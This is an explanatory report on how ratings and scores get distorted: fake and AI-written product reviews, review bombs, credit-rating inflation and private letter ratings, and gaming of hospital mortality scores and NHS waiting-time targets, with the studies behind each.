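Requiring a purchase seems to change the kind of cheating as well as the amount. To post a fake negative review on Amazon, a seller has to buy the rival's product at full price, and all of the rival's other competitors share the benefit. He et al. therefore expect sellers there to post fake praise for their own products rather than attack rivals. On a site that doesn't require a purchase, fake praise and fake attacks both cost almost nothing.

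Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, hides reviews that its software flags as suspicious. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used these hidden reviews as a stand-in for fakes. About 16% of restaurant reviews were hidden, and the share was higher for restaurants with low ratings, independents, and those with many close competitors. The findings on independents and competition match the hotel results, although the two studies measured fakes in quite different ways.

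The Yelp and Amazon findings about who cheats may be closer than they look, even though the Amazon products had good ratings when their sellers started buying reviews. Those sellers were losing sales, and many may have bought reviews before anyone was tracking them. Yelp's filter also misses the more convincing fakes, so the restaurants it flags may be the clumsier cheats.

### Machine-written reviews and the new bans

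In the Amazon market for bought reviews, a seller's main expense was the product given away, and the scarce resource was a reviewer in the United States with an Amazon account and a history of reviews. Language models can write a plausible review for almost nothing, but they don't supply such reviewers, so they should make much more difference on a site where anyone can post.

It also makes detection by wording less reliable. *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) examines who reviewed which products. Honest reviewers come from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews draw on the same small pool of people, so their products have many reviewers in common. A program using only these connections identified buyers of fake reviews with 82% accuracy, against 77% for one using only the text. Sellers would find it hard to recruit new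 reviewers for each product, even though they can have a review rewritten in seconds.

The amount of AI-written text doesn't measure the amount of fraud, because an honest customer can ask a chatbot to write up their opinion. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting such text, estimated in 2025 that about 3% of the most prominent reviews of 500 bestselling Amazon products were AI-written, and most of those came from verified purchases.

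American and British authorities have tightened the law. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case in 2019 against a seller of weight-loss supplements that bought Amazon reviews. A rule that took effect in October 2024 lets it seek a fine for each fake review, including AI-written ones, and in December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies. Britain's ban began in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Two months later, Amazon promised the UK's competition regulator that it would punish sellers who inflate their ratings, which He and colleagues had rarely seen it do. These letters and promises are evidence of effort by the authorities, but somebody would have to go back into the Facebook groups and count to know whether fakes have become rarer.

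### How websites handle review bombs

Most fake praise is motivated by money, but a review bomb usually starts with a grievance. The reviewers may be sincere customers, so a search for paid accounts will miss them. Researchers look instead at the timing of the reviews, the reviewers' past behaviour, and whether the text is about the product. Venera Tomaselli, Giulio Cantone and Valeria Mazzeo did this for *The Last of Us Part II*, a video game that users of the review site Metacritic bombed in June 2020. Defenders responded with top marks, and the ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. An average of such ratings mostly reflects which side posted more of them.

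Websites have tried remedies that limit when people can rate or whose ratings count. Metacritic now makes users wait 36 hours after a game's release before they can rate it, which gives them time to play it. Since 2019, the default audience score on the film site Rotten Tomatoes has counted only people whose ticket purchase the site can confirm. This keeps out people who never saw the film, but not ticket buyers who are angry about something else.

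Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for PC games, goes further and judges whether reviews are on topic. It announced in 2019 that software would flag unusual bursts of reviews and that staff would then investigate. If staff decide that the complaints are off-topic, the reviews stay visible, but the game's score excludes all reviews from that period, including honest ones. Players can change a setting to count them again.

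It is hard to decide which reviews are off-topic. Valve counts a complaint as relevant if it bears on how happy future buyers will be with the game. It treats complaints about copy protection as off-topic, although plenty of players care about copy protection. Valve also takes a cut of each sale, so it has some financial interest in the decision. In May 2024, Sony announced that PC players of *Helldivers 2* would have to link a PlayStation account, which people in many countries couldn't open. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews within days, and Sony dropped the plan. The game itself hadn't changed, but anyone thinking of buying it in one of those countries needed to know about the requirement.

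### The ChatGPT wave

The same question arose for an AI product in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to deleting an account, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

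*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the market research firm Sensor Tower on one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store. They rose by 775% on Saturday 28 February, doubled on Sunday, and rose a further 480% on Monday to more than 5,000. Monday's figure implies that the app had been getting only about 50 one-star reviews a day, so the 775% rise that made the headlines brought the daily total to about 430. Monday's reviews outnumbered the whole weekend's by nearly four to one.

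The wave of reviews didn't reflect a change in the app, which wrote emails and answered questions as well on Saturday as it had on Friday. Most users kept using it. The number of people removing the app almost quadrupled on Saturday, but by Lee's figures the number of daily US users was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

The reviews were more informative about the company. The reviewers were objecting to something OpenAI had really done, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes him as saying the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also said OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

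So the wave was largely sincere and partly justified, but people were using an app rating to protest a military contract. The ratings would have misled someone choosing an app to help with homework. Someone who cared about military contracts would have learned from the one-star ratings that people were angry, but not whether they opposed all military work, distrusted the safeguards or disliked the timing. Altman maintained that the contract contained the same core limits that Anthropic had asked for, and the ratings could not settle whether he was right. A verified-purchase rule would have made little difference, because the app is free to download.

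### What the averaging rule does to a bomb

How much damage a wave does depends heavily on how the website turns reviews into a score. Suppose an app has 100,000 reviews, 95% five-star and 5% one-star, for an average of 4.8. It normally gets 2,000 reviews a week in the same proportions. Then 5,000 extra one-star reviews arrive within a few days.

| Reviews counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews ever posted | 4.62 | 5 |
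| Last four weeks | 3.34 | 5 |
| Last week | 2.09 | 1 |

The lifetime mean barely moves, but it recovers slowly. At 2,000 reviews a week, it would still be only 4.71 after another 50 weeks. The one-week mean drops sharply and returns to 4.8 as soon as the wave leaves the window. A website should average all reviews if it wants to protect a product from a brief protest, and use a short window if it wants to show that something has just happened.

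The median, or middle review, resists a small attack. If the other reviews are all five-star, it stays at 5 until the one-star reviews outnumber them, then drops straight to 1. The median also leaves out most of what shoppers want to know. If more than half of the reviews for each of two kettles are five-star, both have a median of 5, even if one kettle breaks four times as often.

Excluding the bombed days, as Steam does, restores the 4.8 under every rule in the table. That is the right result if the complaint was irrelevant, but if it was about a change for the worse, the exclusion removes new information from the score.

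Short windows also reward improvement. In the second part of her dissertation, He estimated that giving more weight to recent ratings would substantially increase the rate at which developers improved their mobile games. A developer whose score depends on thousands of old complaints has less reason to fix problems.

But a short window also makes praise cheaper to fake. Take a kettle that deserves 3.9 stars, has 500 reviews and gets 25 more each week. If its seller buys 25 five-star reviews in one week, the lifetime average rises to only 3.95, but that week's average rises to 4.45, enough to overtake an honest kettle with 4.4. The seller can then stop and buy more whenever sales drop. Amazon took a median of 53 days to delete a review, so most fakes would have counted toward a one-week score for the full week before Amazon removed them.

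## Credit ratings before and after changes in who pays

A company that borrows money usually pays its rater directly, whereas a kettle seller who wants praise has to pay strangers for it. A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, the safest debts get AAA, and each step down, such as from BBB to BBB-, is a notch. Anything below BBB- counts as speculative, or "high yield". Investors use the grades to decide which bonds to buy and how much interest to ask for.

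*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) recounts how American regulation made the grades valuable to borrowers as well. Regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and let private agencies decide which bonds those were. A borrower whose grade falls below BBB- therefore loses some possible lenders, even if those lenders still consider it creditworthy. In the 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began recognising certain agencies, without supervising them directly.

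### S&P's change in 1974

Investors used to pay for credit ratings through subscriptions. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In the four years between, Moody's took its fees from borrowers and S&P from investors, while both rated many of the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the change, S&P graded the same bond lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimated the effect on the borrower's interest rate at about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of roughly $51 million.

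S&P raised its grades only on bonds for which it could expect higher fees, or whose borrowers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better grade.

Comparing S&P with Moody's controls for anything that affected both agencies, such as a recession or the SEC's recognition. But Moody's was already charging borrowers, so its ratings aren't a neutral standard. The comparison shows that S&P's ratings rose to Moody's level, but not whether they had been too harsh before or were too generous afterwards.

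Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues for the more flattering answer. A borrower under contract with an agency has a reason to show it private plans and accounts, so that agency may know more than one that works from public documents. Bonsall also compared the agencies before and after each changed who paid it, but looked at what happened to the borrowers next. When the agency paid by borrowers gave the more optimistic rating, the borrower tended to earn higher profits later. After the change, agencies paid by borrowers also became better at predicting default than those paid by investors, and predicted it earlier.

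These results are compatible. S&P could have become more lenient with lucrative clients and better informed about all of them. The concentration among weaker borrowers fits both explanations, since private information probably matters most when the public financial statements look doubtful. The link with fees fits favouritism better. For a reader who wants to tell safe bonds from risky ones, Bonsall's evidence is more useful because it compares the grades with defaults and profits rather than with another agency's grades. It doesn't show that the arrangement would stay harmless as the business grew.

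### More agencies and more complicated bonds

Fitch was a minor agency until the 1990s, when it grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. Its market share grew more in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to study how competition affected the two incumbents in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* Where Fitch's share grew, the incumbents' ratings rose, followed the interest rates on the bonds less closely, and became worse at predicting default.

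Borrowers were paying throughout, so a change in who pays can't explain this decline. A borrower that can turn to a third agency can threaten to leave, which gives its fee more influence. Fitch may also have grown fastest in industries where borrowers were already looking for leniency, so some of the decline might have happened without Fitch's growth.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI. It warns that without strong oversight, these companies might compete by lowering their standards, and cites the rating agency S&P, which had to withdraw some ratings because of errors and then recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

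Before the financial crisis of 2008, rating agencies competed for their most lucrative business in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To create a CDO, a bank pools many debts and sells claims on the pool in slices. Losses fall on the lowest slice first and the AAA slice last. Investors accept the least interest on the AAA slice, so the bank earns more if the agency lets that slice be larger. If an agency's model supports a 60% AAA slice on a $500 million pool but the agency allows 70%, the bank can sell another $50 million of debt at the AAA price.

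John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), comparing the size of the AAA portion that one leading rating agency approved with the size its main model supported. The agency often approved a larger AAA portion than the model supported, and the difference was largest for CDOs where the model supported the smallest portion. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA.

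Adjusting a model can be good judgement, because analysts may know things it leaves out. But the CDOs that got larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, which is hard to explain if the adjustments reflected better information. Herpfer and Maturana write in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* that other studies of the period found agencies were more optimistic about bonds from clients that brought them more business.

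*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) places less blame on incentives and asks whether any agency could have been as accurate as a AAA grade on these products implied. If the information available on the day of the rating looks much the same for CDOs that will fail and CDOs that won't, even an honest agency has a limited ability to tell them apart. This could explain why so many grades were wrong, but not why the adjustments favoured the clients. An honest agency that knew its evidence was weak could also have given fewer AAAs.

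### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

The agencies maintained that inflated ratings were a problem with complicated products like CDOs. Herpfer and Maturana tested this on ordinary corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney took out one such loan, for up to $2.25 billion, in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have raised the rate by 0.01 percentage points, adding up to $225,000 a year in interest. The median downgrade in the sample would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year.

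An agency that judges only the risk of default should ignore what a downgrade would cost its client. Herpfer and Maturana found that when a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, agencies were 26% less likely to make it, a drop from about 2.6% to about 1.9% a quarter. The effect was stronger when that agency's rating set the interest rate, and for clients likely to be more profitable to the agency.

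Confident borrowers might choose loans with steep penalties because they don't expect a downgrade, so Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loan over time. Its table of penalties was fixed at the start, but the cost of the next downgrade changed as the borrower's rating rose or fell. The result held in this comparison and after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their trouble from the agencies. Among companies with the same rating, those with costlier downgrades were closer to default on a standard measure.

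The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the problem, because they charged a margin over the benchmark rate that was about 6% higher where a downgrade would be costlier. They also sold those loans sooner. A year after a loan began, investors trading it demanded less of this extra margin, so less informed buyers probably bore much of the cost.

S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their pre-crisis ratings and renewed their commitment to accuracy. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies' tendency to be more lenient when a downgrade would be costly was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no sign that it weakened after the settlements.

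### Ratings that only a few people see

Most of these grades were public, so other investors could at least criticise them. American life insurers have bought more and more bonds with private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to the borrower and a few investors. Their holdings of these bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. The three big agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller specialised agencies rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

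A bond's grade determines how much capital, meaning its own money available to absorb losses, an insurer must hold against it. State regulators set the rules together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer must hold about $1.5 million against a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+ or BB.

In 2021, regulators made insurers' capital requirements depend on finer differences in credit ratings. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* that every bond from AAA to A- had previously required the same capital, 0.39% of its value. Insurers therefore had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in that range, which paid the most. The new rules have 20 steps instead of six, and require 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A-. For a $100 million bond, the difference in required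 capital between those two grades went from nothing to $860,000. The reform removed that incentive to buy riskier bonds, but gave insurers a reason to care about almost every notch.

Gschossmann and colleagues calculated how much more capital each insurer's existing bonds would require under the new rules. Insurers facing larger increases moved further into privately rated bonds. An increase one standard deviation larger raised the privately rated share of an insurer's bonds by 0.77 percentage points, about half of the pre-reform average of 1.57%. The shift was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare.

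The hard-hit insurers bought bonds with private ratings, including some sold on the public market. If they had simply wanted private investments, which often pay more because they are hard to sell, they would probably also have moved towards privately sold bonds with public ratings, but they didn't.

### How generous are the private grades?

The regulators produced the first widely quoted figure for the difference. The NAIC's own analysts grade some securities directly. In 2023, insurers replaced the NAIC's grade with a private letter rating for 109 securities. About 97% of them got a better grade, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches, up from about 2.4 in 2020, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the average was 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones, and that 17 of the securities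 moved from high yield to investment grade.

The comparison is seriously flawed because insurers chose which securities to move. An insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better grade, so grades would improve even if the agencies were unbiased, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's theory of rating shopping. The average improvement of 1.9 notches at the larger agencies may mostly reflect shopping or strict grading by the NAIC, but the extra notch at the smaller agencies is more suspicious.

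After complaints from the industry, the NAIC removed the report from its website. The NAIC said the report would "undergo further editorial work" (NAIC, 2025). More than a year later, the NAIC still hadn't published a new version.

Comparing grades with later losses avoids the shopping problem, since a bond that deserved its better grade should perform like other bonds with that grade. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School did this in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026) by counting impairments, which insurers record when they no longer expect to recover a bond's full value. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to become impaired as publicly rated ones with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. On this measure, the private grades were two to three notches too high,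 so a private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. Agencies also downgraded privately rated bonds less often.

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the three agencies that issue most of these ratings, published a rebuttal by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). An impairment is an accounting decision by the insurer, not a default, and the Columbia count weights all impairments equally, whatever their size. The data don't identify which agency rated which bond. The Columbia researchers estimated that accurate grades would require insurers to hold over $4 billion more capital, which KBRA points out is only about 0.5% of the industry's total. KBRA also argues that the evidence is strongest for speculative bonds, about 10% of privately rated holdings, but that the researchers applied a two-notch correction to all privately rated holdings.

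KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but several of these objections are sound. The most important one concerns the extrapolation to all private ratings, because most of the money is in the supposedly safe bonds. The industry total is less reassuring than KBRA suggests, because the shortfall wouldn't be spread evenly. A few insurers have more than 20% of their rated portfolios in privately rated debt.

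Drexler and Polacek (2026) address the objection about impairments in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study. They counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which covers grades of CC and worse. After controlling for grade and other bond features, they found that privately rated bonds were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to default. That amounts to roughly one notch of rating inflation, compared with two to three in the Columbia study.

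They also found the inflation in a different part of the rating scale. Among bonds rated BBB+ or better, the difference was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches, and among riskier bonds there was none. This weakens KBRA's argument that only speculative bonds are in doubt, but the studies therefore disagree about which private grades to distrust. There were only 64 defaults among the privately rated bonds, so a few different outcomes could change the result. The measure of default may also make private ratings look better than they are, because a bond's NAIC category normally follows from its rating, and if an agency is slow to downgrade a bond, its default is counted late.

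| Evidence on private letter ratings | Estimated generosity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC, 109 securities that changed rater | 2.74 notches | Insurers chose which securities to move |
| Columbia, later impairments | 2 to 3 notches | Impairment isn't default, and agencies are unidentified |
| Chicago Fed, later defaults | About 1 notch overall, 3 for safer bonds | Only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds |

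Interest rates alone would overstate rating inflation. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than comparable public ones, roughly the difference between grades three notches apart. Drexler and Polacek estimate that much of this gap compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. A rating isn't supposed to measure that, so counting it as inflation would be unfair to the agencies.

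Once Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with similar interest rates, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. Buyers had apparently recognized that the grades were unreliable and asked for enough interest to cover the real risk. The private grades did little to predict which bonds would default. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that correcting the grades would remove about half of the apparent fall in risk that followed the 2021 reform. The regulator was the most likely to be misled, because its formula had to accept each grade as given.

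### Payment, secrecy or money tied to the grade

Private letter ratings suggest that making investors pay instead of borrowers would not be enough to prevent inflated ratings. Drexler and Polacek describe them as ratings that the investor pays for, although KBRA discloses fees from borrowers and underwriters as well as insurers. An insurer wants to avoid losses, but a generous grade also lets it earn a risky bond's interest while holding only the capital required for a safe one. S&P's subscribers before 1974 mostly had no such reason to want a bond graded too high.

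In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li describe their experiment testing whether investors' interests can directly bias a rater. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts and received the output of a standard credit model. Some learned that an important client would gain if the rated company did well, and others that the client had bet against it. The students gave higher grades in the first case and lower grades in the second. The bias shrank when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice it.

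Students may yield to the conflict of interest more easily than professionals with a reputation to protect, but the conflict does occur in practice. In 2013, the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid, for falsely stating that it didn't know its subscribers' positions. In at least three cases, the founder, who was also the main analyst, had received information about a client's position. Egan-Jones is now one of the three main issuers of private letter ratings to life insurers.

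Ratings that investors pay for can still be useful alongside those that borrowers pay for. Herpfer and Maturana cite research by Han Xia (2014), which found that investor-paid ratings can discipline the agencies that borrowers pay. A second rating helps if the people paying for it have different interests from those paying for the first.

Secrecy probably makes matters worse, but the evidence is weaker. The students' behaviour suggests that scrutiny restrains bias, and only a small group can scrutinise a private letter. Bonds sold on the public market with only a private rating also paid the largest premium, 2.22 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for privately sold bonds. This might mean buyers are wary when a borrower chooses secrecy without needing it. Yet KBRA and Morningstar say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings. A fair test would compare each agency's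 public and private grades for similar bonds, but the insurers' data don't identify the agency.

The best-supported explanation for lenient ratings is that money depends on the grade. In the loans Herpfer and Maturana studied, the ratings were public and borrowers paid for them throughout, but agencies became more lenient as the cost of a downgrade rose. The insurers that lost most from the 2021 reform bought more private ratings. Both findings fit Frankel and Kartik's account, in which higher stakes make a score less informative.

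The legal value of a high grade affects ratings only if someone who wants one can influence the rater by paying. S&P's grades rose after it switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, while the legal value of a grade was the same for S&P and Moody's. Who pays seems to determine whose interests a rater favors, and the rules attached to the grade determine how much the payer wants a high one. The same would apply to AI companies that pay their own evaluators if a law or an insurer attached money to the result.

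### What the insurance regulators plan to do

The NAIC has mostly chosen to check the raters rather than weaken the incentive by making capital depend less on the grade. It first required insurers to prove that their private ratings existed and then, from 2022, to supply the agency's written reasons. In 2024, it adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings, which *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes. The NAIC's analysts flag a suspicious rating, ask the insurers that hold the bond for information, and work out their own grade. They can recommend removing the rating only if it is at least three notches away from theirs. A panel of state regulators hears from the insurer and, if the insurer wishes, the agency, and then votes.

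The threshold is high compared with the inflation the studies describe. A rating two notches too generous would stay in place, though the Columbia researchers think inflation of that size is close to normal. If the panel removes a rating, the insurer may use another agency's rating of the same bond, so a borrower with several ratings could fall back on the next one. The NAIC expects to use the procedure rarely, for the most egregious cases. The power formally took effect on 1 January 2026, but Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026) reported that the computer systems and data agreements it required weren't ready.

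A broader plan would check the agencies themselves. Each agency currently tells the NAIC how its grades translate into the NAIC's categories, and the NAIC accepts this. The draft from NAIC (2026) calls this "blind reliance" and counts more than 152,000 securities that depended on it in 2024. Under the draft, staff would compare how agencies grade similar bonds, look for bonds whose interest rates are out of line with their grades, and examine fast-growing agencies and types of bond more closely. They wouldn't rule on whether any single grade was correct. Existing agencies would keep provisional approval for three years while the reviews took place.

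Insurers, rating agencies and others sent in about 90 pages of comments (Hilton, 2026, *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*). S&P warned that comparing agencies with one another could encourage "herd behavior", since the safest way to avoid an investigation is to give the same grade as everyone else. Fitch wanted regulators to judge agencies on their records of defaults and rating changes. In August 2026, the working group sent the plan back for revision. In September, the NAIC was planning tighter rules for insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, including new checks on ratings (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*).

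Fitch's proposal uses the better measure, but it is slow, and many newer kinds of private debt have hardly any history of defaults. Interest rates are available from the first day, and the Chicago results suggest that they contain information the private grades lack. The draft would use the rate at which the bond was first sold, which is harder to distort than a later valuation because a buyer who accepts too little interest to make a bond look safe loses money. The draft would also flag honest ratings of bonds that pay more only because they are hard to sell, so the staff would still have to find out why each flagged bond pays more.

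## Hospital and nursing home scores checked against independent records

Hospital scores are quicker to check than bond grades, because death registers, insurance claims and payrolls exist whether or not anyone is grading the hospital. Insurance regulators may wait years for enough bonds to default before they know whether a grade was too generous.

A hospital's death rate is the most obvious score, but it makes hospitals that accept very sick patients look dangerous. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing a hospital's deaths to the number expected at an average hospital with the same patients.

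### How risk adjustment works and how to beat it

Suppose that 1% of low-risk heart surgery patients and 6% of high-risk ones die across a state, and that 2% of all patients die. The first two columns below compare two hospitals that each operate on 1,000 people. Hospital B has fewer deaths than Hospital A, but more than an average hospital would have with B's patients. The state calculates a hospital's risk-adjusted rate by dividing its actual deaths by its expected deaths and multiplying by the statewide rate of 2%.

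| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital B after turning away 20 frail patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| High-risk patients | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Expected deaths | 35 | 15 | 13.8 |
| Actual deaths | 28 | 18 | 13.2 |
| Unadjusted death rate | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The third column shows how hospital B can get around the correction. Its surgeons can see that 20 of the 100 high-risk patients are unusually frail, with a 20% chance of dying even at an average hospital. The state's data list them only as "high risk", so the formula expects 6% of them to die. Refusing those 20 removes 4.8 actual deaths from B's record but only 1.2 expected ones. Its score goes from worse than the state average to better, although its surgeons are no more skilled. If 40% of the refused patients die without surgery, about three more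 people die than if B had operated.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two more reasons why a surgeon might avoid sick patients even if the formula were right on average. First, good and bad surgeons get similar results on healthy patients, so a bad surgeon who treats only healthy people is hard to spot. Second, luck affects a surgeon's score. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with an expected death rate of 2% has about a one in seven chance of at least four deaths, which would at least double the surgeon's published rate. A surgeon who fears bad publicity more than they value good publicity will want to avoid patients whose results are hard to predict.

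### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for named surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years.

Dranove and colleagues objected that such studies counted only people who had surgery. If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, deaths after surgery can fall while deaths among everyone who needed surgery rise. The researchers used Medicare records, which cover nearly all older Americans, to follow people admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons can decline to do a bypass, which is usually planned, but people having a heart attack generally go to hospital regardless of the published scores. Dranove and colleagues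 compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill they had been.

Between 1990 and 1994, that earlier spending fell by 7.0% for bypass patients in the two states and barely changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. So bypass patients in the two states had become healthier, although the local population hadn't. After adjustment for other differences between hospitals and states, the illness of bypass patients fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states.

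A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Hospitals also did fewer angioplasties, which open a blocked artery without major surgery, and were slower to start treatment. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the scores had done harm, at least in the short run.

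Some of the gains were real. Severely ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped for them, and the patients within each hospital became more alike, as one would expect if sick people and their doctors were using the scores to find better care. Something else could have changed in the two states at the same time, and hospital spending in the previous year is a crude measure of illness, since more than two-thirds of heart attack patients had none. But the contrast between bypass patients and heart attack patients is hard to explain without selection. In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the scores.

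Eric Peterson and colleagues gave the most direct reply in 1998. Among Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. They also found no sign that New York was sending its difficult cases to other states. But they still counted only people who had surgery, so their result doesn't answer the main objection.

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, studied why surgeons respond to published scores. A score might lose a surgeon patients, or it might show the surgeon that colleagues were doing better. Kolstad separated the two effects by looking at information that was new to Pennsylvania's surgeons and unrelated to what patients would do about it. Surgeons' response to this information was four times as large as their response to profit. This is good evidence that professional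 pride matters and that a rating can have an effect even if the public ignores it. But an embarrassed surgeon could also improve a score by turning patients away, so the motive alone doesn't establish that the improvement was real.

Pennsylvania collected the data for years before patients could see the scores. Patients couldn't use the scores to choose between surgeons or hospitals in that period, so Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do health care report cards cause providers to select patients*, reasoned that any change must have come from the surgeons and hospitals themselves. Better surgery and easier patients would both have lowered the death rate, but it moved by only 0.05 percentage points, so probably neither happened. The blog Healthcare Economist, in *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), compared this with the result from Dranove and colleagues and concluded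 that scores change behaviour, for better and worse, only once they are public. This fits Frankel and Kartik's theory that a wider audience raises the stakes and so encourages gaming.

### Targets in the English health service

Waiting times are easier to misrecord than deaths. From 2001 to 2005, the English government rated every National Health Service (NHS) organisation from zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met a few targets. Managers of zero-star organisations risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

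Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target existed before the star ratings, and many services had missed it by a wide margin. Once it counted towards the ratings, recorded performance rose sharply. But a chart of one service's response times had a spike just before eight minutes and a sudden drop just after. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

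Such bunching is a sign of a problem because real response times should vary smoothly. Suppose a service records 100 arrivals in the seventh minute, 150 in the eighth, 45 in the ninth and 90 in the tenth. Without the target, one would expect about 100 in the eighth and 95 in the ninth, so about 50 calls seem to have been moved from the ninth minute to the eighth. Faster driving would shorten response times across the whole range, and it would be strange for crews to drive faster only on calls that were about to miss the target by a few seconds.

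Bunching doesn't always mean that somebody has altered a record. English emergency departments had to treat and then admit or discharge almost all patients within four hours, and a nurse could see which patient had been there for three hours and forty minutes. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the spike in departures just before the limit and estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, some probably just to meet the target. The deaths come from a separate record that the emergency department doesn't control, so they are much stronger evidence of a real gain than the recorded times are.

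Bevan and Hood report that hospitals claimed to have dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they were dealt with that quickly. People remember waiting times poorly and probably overestimate them, but a 19-point gap is large. Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock started only when patients came in.

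In 2001, the National Audit Office similarly found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists for operations, affecting about 6,000 patients. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 patients had lost some vision as a result. The hospital's figures for new patients were accurate, but the target for them led it to cut other care, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory of several tasks predicts.

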